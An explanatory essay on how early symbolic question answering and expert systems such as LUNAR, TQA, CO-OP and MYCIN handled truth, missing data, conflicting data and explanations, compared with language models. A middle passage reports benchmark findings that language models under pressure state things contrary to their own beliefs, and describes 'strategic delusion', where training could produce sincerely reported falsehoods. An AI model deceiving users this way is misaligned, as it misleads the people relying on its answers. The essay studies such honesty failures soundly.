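# What early knowledge-based question answering systems teach about making AI truthful

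## Two ways for a machine to answer a question

A question answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, researchers built these systems from facts and rules written by hand, in notations that other people could read and correct. Most systems in use today instead use a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which stores its knowledge in numerical weights rather than explicit statements. The two designs share almost no mechanisms, but both can return answers that are fluent and false. The builders of the older systems spent about thirty years learning where false answers come from, and they could look for the causes by reading the facts and rules in their programs.

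The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is enough to compare the two. Finding the answer, Austin, takes two steps because the question does not mention Texas.

### Looking the answer up

A symbolic program parses the question (works out its grammatical structure), looks up or infers the answer, and reports it. LUNAR, which answered questions about the chemistry of moon rocks, worked roughly this way. *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* (Woods, 1978) describes how LUNAR's front end turned an English sentence into a small disposable program, which another component then ran against the data. For the Dallas question, that program would find a state S that contains Dallas, then find the city that is the capital of S.

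The answers come from the knowledge base, the program's store of explicit facts and rules. Suppose it holds these four entries:

- Fact 1: Dallas is the seat of Dallas County.
- Fact 2: Dallas County is in Texas.
- Fact 3: The capital of Texas is Austin.
- Rule 1: If a city is the seat of a county, and that county is in a state, then that state contains the city.

Rule 1 is a production rule, an "if these conditions hold, then conclude this" statement that a program can apply and a person can read. The inference engine is the part of the program that applies rules to facts. It contains nothing about Texas, so it could also run on a knowledge base about bacteria.

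The engine starts with the goal of finding a state that contains Dallas. No fact gives this directly, but the conclusion of Rule 1 has the right form, so the engine takes the rule's two conditions as new goals. It looks for a county whose seat is Dallas and finds Dallas County in Fact 1. It then looks for the state that county is in and finds Texas in Fact 2. Both conditions hold, so the engine concludes that Texas contains Dallas. The remaining goal, the capital of Texas, matches Fact 3, and the program prints "Austin".

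This procedure is called backward chaining. It works from a goal back through the rules to the facts that would establish it. An engine can also run forward, from the facts to whatever follows from them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (1984) illustrates the difference with two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". A forward-chaining program that has A derives B and then C. A backward-chaining program whose goal is C looks for B, therefore looks for A, and finally tries to find out whether A is true. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on antibiotics, mostly worked backward. It was an expert system, a program that uses a specialist's knowledge, usually written as rules, to give advice in a narrow field. Knowledge engineers interview the specialists and turn what they say into rules and facts.

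### Predicting the answer

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses its weights to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the weights to improve these predictions over a very large body of text. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model continues with "Austin", though it has no stored entry like Fact 3 to look up.

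The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, as the symbolic program does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network, easier to interpret, to approximate the model's internal computations with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognizable concept. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for the idea of a capital, made the model more likely to output "Austin".

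A trace through a stand-in network is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers intervened in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento".

That is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku takes an intermediate step through Texas on this question, but not that the model contains a knowledge base. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the answer. The model's steps are also far harder to access than a written fact. Anyone with a text editor can change Fact 3, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had to train the second network, label its features by hand and check the result by experiment. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

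Training a model to predict text also doesn't directly train it to be truthful. Prediction yields many correct answers because what people write is often correct, but people also write down their misconceptions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would repeat the misconception that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

### Truthful, sound, honest, calibrated

People loosely call both kinds of system "accurate", "honest" and "reliable". Four properties need separate names, because a system can have one without having another.

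| Property | What has to match | A failure on the Dallas question |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The statement and the world | The system answers "Houston" |
| Soundness relative to a knowledge base | The statement and what the stored facts and rules imply | The knowledge base implies Austin, but a bug in the engine makes it print "Houston" |
| Honesty | The statement and what the system represents as true | A model that answers "Austin" to a neutral question writes "Houston" in a brochure for a client who wants it |
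| Calibration | Stated confidence and the share of answers that are right | The system gives 90% confidence for each of a hundred capitals and gets sixty right |

Suppose that whoever typed in the facts made a mistake, and Fact 3 reads "The capital of Texas is Houston". The engine goes through the same steps as before, all of them valid, and prints "Houston". In logic, a proof procedure is sound if everything it derives is a logical consequence of the knowledge base. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, writes this as "if KB ⊢ g, then KB ⊨ g". The left side means that the procedure can derive g from the knowledge base, and the right side means that g must be true whenever everything in the knowledge base is true. Soundness therefore guarantees a true answer only if everything in the knowledge base is true, and here Fact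 3 is false.

The guarantee is still useful for finding errors. *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, from the same textbook, explains that a sound procedure derives something false only if it used a false entry. If a sound engine wrongly answers "Houston", somebody can find the bad entry. However, a right answer does not show that the entries behind it are right. A knowledge base that put Dallas County in Oklahoma and gave Austin as Oklahoma's capital would still produce "Austin".

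Truthfulness as a goal for AI systems, distinct from honesty, comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They defined three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. If a symbolic program's "beliefs" are whatever its knowledge base implies, then a sound inference engine makes it honest, and its truthfulness depends on whether the entries are true. So builders of expert systems hardly needed a separate concept of honesty and could spend their effort on the entries. But nobody has a list of a language model's beliefs, so its honesty and the truth of its beliefs each need their own test.

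Evans and colleagues pointed out that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements satisfies all three definitions, so truthfulness is only worth pursuing together with informativeness. Their standard always allows abstention, which means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question has none. In practice, they also relaxed "never false" to avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false.

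Calibration is a property of a set of answers. If a system gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence in each and about ninety are right, it is well calibrated, but it has still stated about ten falsehoods. Evans and colleagues counted calibration as part of a broader kind of truthfulness, along with not misleading people with true statements. They also wanted systems to have these qualities, but thought them too vague to base a standard on.

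Evans and colleagues preferred a truthfulness standard to an honesty standard mainly because honesty is hard to check. It is unclear what it means for a given AI system to believe something, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected would have a motive to make its workings hard to interpret. Requiring a system to state only what it believes also leaves a loophole. If a false statement earns a reward, training may produce a system that believes the falsehood and reports it sincerely, which they called strategic delusion. A truthfulness standard closes this loophole because a judge compares the statement with the world and can ignore the system's beliefs. But somebody then has to know, or at least decide, what is true, and Evans and colleagues worried that whoever decides could be politically captured.

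Later work has partly answered the objection about checking. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treated a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. They first gave the model a task in which a false statement would be convenient, such as drafting a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions where the answer was yes or no, and compared the results. None of the leading models in their main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are certainly out of date, but the opposite correlations are a good reason to measure accuracy and honesty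 separately. This definition of belief is still behavioral, and it fails when a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, in which case the benchmark records "no belief". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further and concludes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

*Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) objects that the 2021 definition of honesty leaves out too much. It borrows an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, and she believes it, but she had a date with him the night before. The paper proposes that an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person objective reasons for trust. Negligent falsehoods then count as dishonest.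 So does strategic delusion, because the sincere statement is one step in a larger deception. This definition is closer to what people ordinarily mean by honesty, but it doesn't make honesty easier to check, which was a large part of the original worry. A judge would now have to establish the purpose of the conversation as well as the speaker's beliefs.

These terms are still used in different ways. In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, "truthful" means sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true, which the 2021 terms call honesty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses "honest" for a system whose probability estimates are calibrated and unaffected by what its answers might cause, and acknowledges that such a system can be mistaken. The 2021 terms are the most convenient for a comparison with knowledge bases because they distinguish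 the two places where the Houston answer could have gone wrong.

### Where the trouble starts

The symbolic program's knowledge base has no entries on Germany, so it can't name the capital of the state containing Nuremberg, which is Munich, the capital of Bavaria. Many early systems treated anything their knowledge base didn't state or imply as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. A program that follows this convention replies that no state contains Nuremberg, in the same format and with the same apparent assurance as it gave for Austin. This is an example of brittleness, which is abrupt failure, often without warning, at or beyond the limits of what a system was built for. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists brittleness among the limitations that turned opinion against expert systems after the boom of the 1980s. A language model answers the Nuremberg question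 easily, but it has limits too, and they are harder to find in advance because nobody wrote down what it covers.

The Houston case is an example of an error in stored knowledge. In a knowledge base, such an error is on a particular line, and a person who finds it can correct it. A language model learns from text that, as Senator notes, nobody has curated, and it spreads what it learns over weights that people can hardly examine. When it produces a hallucination, a plausible false statement, there may be no single place to fix it.

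Explanations are the remaining difficulty. Expert systems often had an explanation facility, a part that shows users why the program needs a piece of information or how it reached its conclusion. In Poole and Mackworth's example, the user is a doctor, who is legally responsible for the treatment and so cannot simply trust the program's diagnosis. The faulty Dallas program could print Rule 1 and Facts 1 to 3 as its reasons, and anyone who knows Texas would spot the mistake. The explanation is faithful because it reports what actually produced the answer, even though the answer is wrong. A language model can also give reasons, either afterward or as a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, but those reasons are also predicted text. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would read the same whether the model had used Dallas's location to work out the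 answer or had memorized the sentence.

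## Answering from a database, 1961 to 1984

In 1961, Bert Green and three colleagues presented BASEBALL, one of the earliest question answering systems, which covered a single year of American League games. Given "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", the program sorted the words into phrases and turned them into a specification list: the month is July, the number of teams is eight, and the number of days is unknown. It then searched its data for entries that matched the list exactly. Paris points out in *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, a survey of question answering programs, that BASEBALL could not make inferences. It could not find an answer that followed from the data but was not stored as an entry.

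QA3, which Cordell Green (a different Green) described in *Theorem Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* (1969), could infer a great deal. It stored facts as sentences of first-order logic, a notation with symbols for "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", and it treated a question as a theorem to prove. Suppose a program of this kind holds the facts and the rule about Dallas from the earlier example. To answer "Which state contains Dallas?", it adds the sentence "No state contains Dallas" and looks for a contradiction, which it finds when it tries Texas. Green's method recorded the value that led to the contradiction, so the program could print "Texas" and not just "yes".

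For a yes-or-no question, QA3 could try to prove the statement and then its negation. If both attempts failed, it could report that it had found no proof. A program with facts only about Texas would then avoid the false "no" that the closed-world assumption produces when someone asks whether any state contains Nuremberg. But "no proof found" could mean either that the facts didn't settle the question or that the program hadn't searched long enough. No general procedure can always recognize that a sentence of first-order logic is unprovable, so a program has to stop searching at some point, even though a longer search might have succeeded.

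### How LUNAR turned a question into a program

LUNAR mostly worked without proofs. The Apollo 11 astronauts had brought back 58 pounds of moon rocks, and NASA stored the results of their chemical analyses in a computer. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Solving the problem of meaning* recounts that in the summer of 1970 NASA officials approached William Woods, a young computer scientist, for a better way to use the database, because only people who knew its conventions could get anything out of it. A geologist who wanted the aluminum content of high-alkali rocks, for example, had to know that the database listed aluminum as AL2O3 and those rocks as TYPEAS.

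Woods had already worked out a method in a 1967 doctoral thesis on airline schedules. Most earlier systems turned a question into a pattern and matched it against the data, so their handling of English depended on the data's layout. Woods started from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea that a sentence's meaning lies in the conditions under which it is true, and wrote those conditions as procedures that a machine could run. In this approach, which Woods called procedural semantics, the meaning of "contain" is a procedure that takes a sample and a substance and returns true or false. To check that the approach did not depend on specially prepared data, Woods next applied it to the grammar that the system's own parser used, and got a program that could take questions about that grammar.

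LUNAR's table of rock chemistry had 13,000 entries, and a separate index of documents by topic had about 10,000. One of Woods's worked examples is the question "What is the average modal plagioclase concentration for lunar samples that contain rubidium?" Plagioclase is a mineral, and "modal" here means that the concentration is for the sample as a whole.

The parser runs first, using a dictionary of about 3,500 words and an augmented transition network, which is a grammar made of states joined by arcs. As it reads, the parser moves along arcs that use up a word, a whole phrase, or nothing. It produces a tree in which "that contain rubidium" belongs to "samples", "samples" belongs to "concentration", and the whole phrase is the subject of "is".

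The semantic interpreter then works down the tree. At each point it looks for a rule whose pattern fits, and each rule supplies a piece of program with gaps for the pieces below it:

- "What is ..." becomes a command to print whatever the subject turns out to be.
- "The", with a singular noun, requires exactly one such thing. LUNAR complains if there is none or more than one.
- "Average" becomes a procedure that averages a set of values.
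- "Modal plagioclase concentration" becomes a request for the table lines that give the overall amount of plagioclase in a sample. Had the question not mentioned any samples, this rule would have assumed all of them.
- "Lunar samples" becomes the list of every sample in the database.
- "That contain rubidium" becomes a test on each sample. The rule for this test applies only if the subject is a sample, the verb is "contain" or "have", and the object is an element, an oxide or an isotope.

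Without some bookkeeping, and with simpler variable names, the finished program looks like this:

```
(FOR THE A / (AVERAGE M / (UNION S / SAMPLES : (CONTAIN S RB) ;
                                   (DATALINE S OVERALL PLAG))) ;
     (PRINTOUT A))
```

The retrieval component runs it by taking the samples one at a time, keeping those for which CONTAIN returns true for rubidium (RB), collecting their plagioclase lines from the table, averaging the values and printing the result. The procedure behind CONTAIN connects it to rocks, and its name resembles the English word only for the programmers' convenience.

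LUNAR turned every question into a combination of the same small procedures, so it could answer questions that nobody had planned for. If it could list the samples for one purpose, it could count them for another. It also relied on many patches. In "the average analysis of breccias for all major elements", the last phrase could belong to "breccias" (a kind of rock) or to "analysis", and only someone who knows chemistry can tell which. LUNAR's parser had a general facility for using meaning to decide such cases, but the demonstration version instead attached the phrase to the nearest word that could take it. Each semantic rule then had to list the other places where the phrase it needed might have ended up. Woods openly distinguished solving a problem like this from getting a system to handle a few cases.

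Woods described two ways a program could answer "Does every sample contain silicon?" It can go through the samples and check whether anyone has found silicon in each, or it can apply inference rules to general facts, such as the assertion that every sample contains some amount of each element. LUNAR mainly used the first method, which is efficient, but the two can disagree. If nobody had analyzed one of the rocks for silicon, checking the samples would give "no", and the general fact would give "yes". Woods defined LUNAR's propositions as true or false "in the data base", a qualification that a geologist could easily forget.

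### What the 1971 demonstration measured

In 1971, lunar geologists at a conference put questions to a preliminary version of LUNAR. Woods reports that the system understood and answered 78% of them correctly. Another 12% failed because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and 10% because of significant problems in parsing or semantic interpretation. Tennant (1980), in *Evaluation of Natural Language Processors*, gives the total as 111 requests, so the three groups contained about 87, 13 and 11.

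LUNAR answered 78% of the questions when the geologists tried it. Later accounts often give the figure as 90%, probably by adding the 12% that failed because of clerical errors, on the grounds that these were trivial and easy to correct during or soon after the demonstration. The higher figure may be a reasonable guess at how a debugged version would have done on the same questions.

The 78% also depends on how the demonstration was run. It included only questions about the contents of the database and excluded comparatives, such as "greater than", which LUNAR could not yet handle. Within those limits, the geologists phrased their questions however they liked, with no instructions beforehand. Tennant adds that an assistant typed the questions and apparently filtered out requests that went beyond the data, which many visitors made before anyone could tell them what the data covered. The typist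 also removed most of the difficulties with spelling, punctuation and abbreviation. A request printed as "K / RB RATIOS" may have reached the typist as a spoken phrase about potassium and rubidium, and the record does not show whether LUNAR would have accepted other ways of typing it. Tennant concludes that the demonstration tested LUNAR's coverage of English, not its coverage of what geologists might want to know.

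LUNAR never went into regular use, so there is no evidence of how well it would have handled a geologist's daily work. "Answered correctly" means that the program retrieved what the question asked for, so an answer based on a faulty measurement in the table would have counted as correct.

Still, hardly anybody else offered numbers. Tennant counted 42 papers on natural language at the main international AI conference of 1977, and only four attempted any evaluation beyond a few examples that had worked. Such examples are a poor guide to how a system will handle other questions. PLANES, a system for questions about aircraft maintenance and flights, could count the maintenances that mechanics performed in a given week but not the flights that a plane performed in May, because its builders had assigned "perform" its most frequent meaning in the data, a maintenance action. LADDER, a system for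 naval data, accepted a question about the distance between a ship and Honolulu but rejected the same question with the two names swapped.

### A year of questions in White Plains

In 1978 the planning department of White Plains, New York, used IBM's Transformational Question Answering system (TQA) to query a file of about 10,000 parcels of land. Before that, staff usually had to ask the city's computing center for a special program to answer a question nobody had anticipated. During the 1974 gasoline shortage, someone searched the records by hand for every gas station so that police could direct traffic there. Damerau (1981) published the record of the year's 788 questions in *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System*.

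| Outcome | Number | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completed: TQA searched the data and replied | 513 | 65.1% |
| Parsing failure: TQA could not work out what to search for | 147 | 18.7% |
| Lookup failure: a word was missing from the dictionary | 119 | 15.1% |
| Search found nothing in the database | 61 | 7.7% |
| Processing broke off, usually because of a machine failure | 53 | 6.7% |
| Program error | 39 | 4.9% |

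The categories overlap, since a user could replace an unknown word and still get an answer. The statistics program also counted every "nothing in the data base" reply as a success, whatever had caused it. Damerau found that most of these 61 replies were genuine, because users had asked about people who owned no property or addresses that did not exist. Excluding all 61 would therefore be too strict, but it would still leave at least 452 questions, or 57%, with some other reply.

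But some of these replies came from misunderstandings. TQA treated "gas station" as a single unit and displayed it as GAS_STATION, and users tended to copy what it displayed. When a user typed "Gas Station" with capitals, TQA treated it as a proper name, searched for land belonging to an owner called Gas Station, and found nothing. The reply correctly answered the question TQA had constructed, but it gave false information to a planner looking for gas stations. It also looked the same as a correct reply about a resident who owned no land. Damerau's team changed what the system displayed so that copying it would be harmless.

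TQA's 65% and LUNAR's 78% do not show that TQA was the weaker system. The TQA record is better evidence of how a database system fails in an office than of how often it fails. The developers repaired TQA throughout the year, sometimes suggested a better wording over the telephone, and later reran the failures on a 1979 version, which handled a little over 60% of them. One member of the department asked most of the questions, and the planners learned which constructions to avoid. Use also fell from 180 questions in March to 8 in December, mainly because a new director had moved the department away from planning work. Damerau made no strong claims about success rates and was more encouraged by what the users said.

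The gas station case fits a later warning from Copestake and Sparck Jones (1990). In *Natural language interfaces to databases*, they argued that any usable interface must make its limits obvious, which is especially hard when it accepts English, because people naturally treat it as an intelligent agent. A system that turns every question into some database query, however unsuitable, may seem to cover a great deal while its users cannot tell where its coverage ends.

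### When the data are silent

When a program understands a question perfectly but its search finds nothing, whether it may answer "no" depends on what a missing entry means.

Reiter (1977) worked this out formally in *On Closed World Data Bases*. One of his examples has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, people would answer c and d. But nothing in the database implies that they don't teach B, so a program that accepts only what the data imply has to return an empty list. Under this rule, called the open-world assumption, somebody would have to enter the eight negative facts as well as the four positive ones, and in most domains the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive.

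The closed-world assumption supplies them automatically. Let DB be the database, P any relation in it (such as "teaches") and c any list of named things. With ⊬ for "does not allow a derivation of" and ¬ for "not", the set of added negative facts is

N = { ¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c) }

A closed-world answer is anything that follows from DB and N together. In the teacher example, N contains "c does not teach B" and "d does not teach B", which gives the expected reply. A program doesn't need to write N out. Reiter proved that, as long as N does not contradict DB, the program can look up the positive facts in the ordinary way and combine the results as sets. Here it finds everyone who teaches B and removes them from the list of teachers.

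Reiter's example of a safe use of the assumption is an airline database, which lists every flight the airline runs and the cities each one connects. Because the list is complete, if it has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, then flight 103 does not connect those cities. Reiter said that the assumption presumes "total knowledge about the domain", and thought that most applications met this condition.

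A table of rock analyses doesn't meet this condition. Suppose nobody has tested a certain sample for rubidium. Nothing in the database states or implies that the sample contains rubidium, so N includes the statement that it doesn't. When a user asks for rocks without rubidium, the program lists this one, though it may contain rubidium. If it does, the answer is false because the program relies on the assumption that someone would have recorded the rubidium. The program's logic is still valid, and every entry in the table may be right.

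A simple repair here is to apply the assumption to a different statement. The table is presumably complete about its own measurements, though not about the rocks, so a program can safely report that it has no record of rubidium in the sample. The plagioclase average that LUNAR computed needs the same care. It covers only the samples in which someone had found rubidium, and it omits without warning any rubidium-bearing rocks that nobody had tested.

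The closed-world assumption can also contradict the database itself. In Reiter's example, a database records that each of four people is in Boston or Vancouver, but it gives locations for only two of them. The program cannot derive that a third person is in Boston, so it adds that she is not. It does the same for Vancouver. She is now in neither city, which contradicts the database. Such contradictions can't arise if the database is consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which are rules and facts that never offer a choice of conclusions. "If X is the seat of a county in Y, then Y contains X" is a Horn clause, but "everyone is in Boston or Vancouver" is not. Even with such a database, the program's answers can still be wrong. The flight table and the rock table both consist of Horn clauses, but only the flight table gives true negative answers.

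Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, examined the version of the idea that a running program can use, in which the program concludes "not P" if every possible attempt to prove P fails. This requires more than QA3's report that it had found no proof, because the search has to be exhaustive. Clark showed that the rule yields only negative facts that follow from a "completed" database, in which the stored entries count as full definitions of the relations. The rule therefore still assumes completeness, although no programmer has to write that assumption down.

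It is also hard to avoid. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, notes that the negation of a simple statement never follows logically from a knowledge base containing only facts and rules like those about Dallas. So whenever such a program answers "no", it relies on the assumption that its knowledge is complete.

### True answers that mislead

Even when the data are complete, "none" can be a misleading answer. For example, someone might ask a university database "Which students got F's in linguistics courses?" when it contains no linguistics courses. The answer "none" is true, but it suggests that there were such courses and that everybody passed. The person asking evidently believed that the courses existed, and the answer does not correct that belief.

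Jerrold Kaplan built a system called CO-OP to catch such cases. Paris explains that the reasoning behind it came from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation expect each other to be as informative as the situation requires. Somebody who asks which students failed a course presumably thinks more than one answer is possible. If the course does not exist, only one answer is possible, so the question rests on a mistake that a cooperative speaker would point out.

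CO-OP translated each question into a graph whose nodes were sets and whose links were relations between them. For the question about F's, the sets included the students, the grade of F and the linguistics courses, with links for getting a grade and for getting it in a course. The program searched the database for combinations that fitted the whole graph and listed the students if it found any. Otherwise, it checked each connected part of the graph, starting with parts as small as "linguistics courses". Each part stood for something the questioner presumed to exist. When CO-OP found an empty one, it replied with something like "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

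The procedure inferred what the questioner presumed from the structure of the question, so it needed no special knowledge of universities and was easy to move to other databases. "I don't know of any" was also a better reply than "there are none", because it stays true if the university teaches linguistics but the registrar forgot to enter the courses.

CO-OP dealt only with users' mistakes about what the database contained, not about what it could contain. Copestake and Sparck Jones describe a university database in which every course has exactly one lecturer. If someone asks which course has more than one, a program can search, find nothing and reply "none", when the helpful answer is that the database never allows more than one. They also imagine a user asking which courses more than eight students go to. The database records who has registered, but the user may think it records who attends.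 The program could return a list of courses, and with no empty set to trigger a correction, the user would be left with a false belief about attendance.

### When the data conflict

A database can contain contradictions as well as gaps, for instance if one laboratory reports rubidium in a sample and another reports none. In *A Syntaxless Question Answering System*, Leal (1973) suggested that when a new statement contradicts a stored one, the program could change the stored value to "I don't know". A user would then have to state the correction twice before it became a fact. Leal did not implement this. It is a reasonable safeguard against a single bad entry, but it discards information. Afterward, nobody can tell a statement with two conflicting reports from one with no reports. A geologist would compare the two laboratories' methods in the first case and order a test in the second.

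Conflicts are worse for a program that reasons by classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose the stored facts include "the sample contains rubidium" and "the sample does not contain rubidium". The first implies that the sample contains rubidium or the moon is made of cheese. The second rules out rubidium, so it follows that the moon is made of cheese. A theorem prover such as QA3 could in principle derive any answer from one pair of conflicting measurements.

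In *How a Computer Should Think* (1977), the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a question answering computer that gets its information from several sources, each usually reliable and none perfect. It has four values, which describe the reports that the computer has received and make no claim about the world:

| Reports received about a statement | Value | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it is true | Told true | Yes |
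| Only that it is false | Told false | No |
| That it is true and that it is false | Both | My sources disagree |
| None | Neither | I have no information |

The untested rock now has its own value, "neither". The closed-world assumption changes "neither" to "told false", and Leal's suggestion changes "both" to "neither".

The values of longer statements follow from the values of their parts. "Not A" swaps the reports of truth and falsity. "A or B" is told true if at least one part is told true, and told false only if both parts are told false. "A and B" is told true only if both parts are told true, and told false if at least one part is told false. These rules block the argument about the cheese. Let A be the statement about rubidium, which has the value "both", and let B be the statement about cheese, which has the value "neither". "A or B" is told true because A is. "Not A" also has the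 value "both", so it is told true as well. Both premises are told true but B is not, so the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B is invalid in Belnap's logic.

Belnap's logic forbids ordinary reasoning by elimination, which people use all the time and which causes no trouble if the data are consistent. Reasoning by elimination is also a simple case of resolution, the rule that QA3 used for all its proofs. A program that follows Belnap's logic therefore gives up many useful inferences to avoid a few disastrous ones. The four values also don't show which report is wrong. Truth maintenance systems addressed that problem by recording the grounds for each conclusion.

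### Representing what is unknown

Some reports do not settle the value of any single statement. Suppose a laboratory reports that at least one of two samples contains rubidium, without saying which. A list that gives each statement a separate value cannot record this information. Belnap handled such reports by keeping several alternative lists of values. Hector Levesque based a general account of incomplete knowledge bases on a similar idea in *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation* (1984).

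Levesque defined a knowledge base by how it responds to two operations. TELL adds a sentence to it, and ASK returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". He defined these replies in terms of possible states of the world. After the report about the two samples, three states remain possible: rubidium is in the first sample only, in the second only, or in both. The knowledge base "knows" a sentence, in Levesque's sense, if the sentence is true in every remaining state.

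"At least one of the samples contains rubidium" is true in all three states, so ASK returns "yes". "The first sample contains rubidium" is true in two of them and false in the third, so ASK returns "unknown". The closed-world assumption would have implied that neither sample contains rubidium, which contradicts the report.

Levesque then added a symbol K to the language, so that sentences could be about the knowledge base as well as the world. If C(x) means that sample x contains rubidium and ∃x means "there is an x such that", two sentences that sound alike in English come apart:

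- K ∃x C(x): the knowledge base knows that some sample contains rubidium.
- ∃x K C(x): there is a particular sample that the knowledge base knows to contain rubidium.

After the laboratory's report, the first sentence is true and the second is false. A user can therefore ask whether there is a rubidium-bearing sample that the system cannot identify, written ∃x (C(x) ∧ ¬K C(x)), where ∧ means "and". The answer is yes, so further tests are worthwhile for the geologist. A knowledge base of this kind may contain very little about rocks, but it can always answer whether it knows something. A language model has no comparable list of what it was told, so deciding when to abstain is much harder for it.

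The K symbol also makes the closed-world assumption visible. For flights, with F(x) for "x is a flight that Air Canada runs", it becomes an ordinary sentence:

∀x (F(x) → K F(x))

Someone can assert that the knowledge base includes every flight the airline runs without asserting the same kind of completeness for the rubidium measurements. Reiter's assumption, by contrast, applied to every relation in the database.

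Keeping track of incomplete knowledge makes answering slower. One report about a pair of samples leaves three possible states, and ten such reports about separate pairs leave 59,049. A program does not have to list them all, but the reasoning can still grow very quickly, and with full first-order logic a search may never end, as with QA3. Answering a simple question from a closed table takes one lookup, which is a strong practical reason to treat tables as complete. But the program cannot check whether a table is complete, so somebody who knows how people collected the data has to decide that for each relation.

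## Programs that explain their reasoning, 1972 to 1996

A planner in White Plains could check one of TQA's replies by looking up the parcel of land. An expert system's advice was harder for a physician to check, because it came from hundreds of rules the physician had never read. MYCIN, which a Stanford team began building in 1972, was one of the first programs to print its reasons on request.

MYCIN gave advice on treating severe bacterial infections, such as meningitis and bacteremia (an infection of the blood). A laboratory can take days to identify a bacterium, and a very sick patient may need antibiotics sooner. MYCIN asked the physician 50 or 60 questions about the patient and any laboratory cultures. It worked out which organisms in the cultures needed treatment, considered which others the patient's circumstances suggested, and recommended drugs to cover them.

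### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

The explanations began as a tool for programmers. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the first version of MYCIN, added a command called RULE, which displayed the LISP code for the rule behind the current question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's 1984 book, recounts that the team then realized an English version would partly justify the question to a physician. In 1973 Gorry, whose group at MIT had built a program for diagnosing kidney failure, argued that experts needed to see the facts and steps behind a program's conclusions, in terms they understood, so that they could correct them. Over the next two years, Randall Davis replaced RULE with two commands, WHY and HOW.

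Both commands relied on a simple method of translation, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe in detail. The team wrote MYCIN's rules from a library of 60 "primitives", small functions such as SAME, which tests whether something has a given property. Each primitive had an English template with blanks. One condition in Rule 009 was

```
(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
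```

and MYCIN printed it as "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg". (The Gram stain is a laboratory dye test that divides bacteria into two large groups, gram-positive and gram-negative.) Because the templates belonged to the primitives, anyone who wrote a new rule from the same primitives got its English version for free.

MYCIN also kept a record called the history tree. For each goal, the tree recorded whether MYCIN had asked the user or tried rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. Because MYCIN chained backward, each missing fact became a new goal one level down in the tree.

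In the published example, MYCIN is trying to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood and has reached its fifteenth question, whether the patient acquired the infection in the hospital. The branch of the tree that leads to this question is:

- Goal: identify the organism.
  - Rule 003 needs the organism's category.
    - Goal: find the category.
      - Rule 037 needs to know whether the infection is hospital-acquired.
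        - Goal: find out whether it is. MYCIN asks question 15.

MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in the hospital, and the user types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN goes up its reasoning tree to the rule that needs the answer, Rule 037, and prints it, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The .8 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's measure of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion.

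The user types WHY again to ask why the category matters. MYCIN goes up another level and prints Rule 003: the blood came from a sterile source, so if the organism matches any members of its category on certain properties, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is one of them. The user could keep asking WHY up to the top of the tree.

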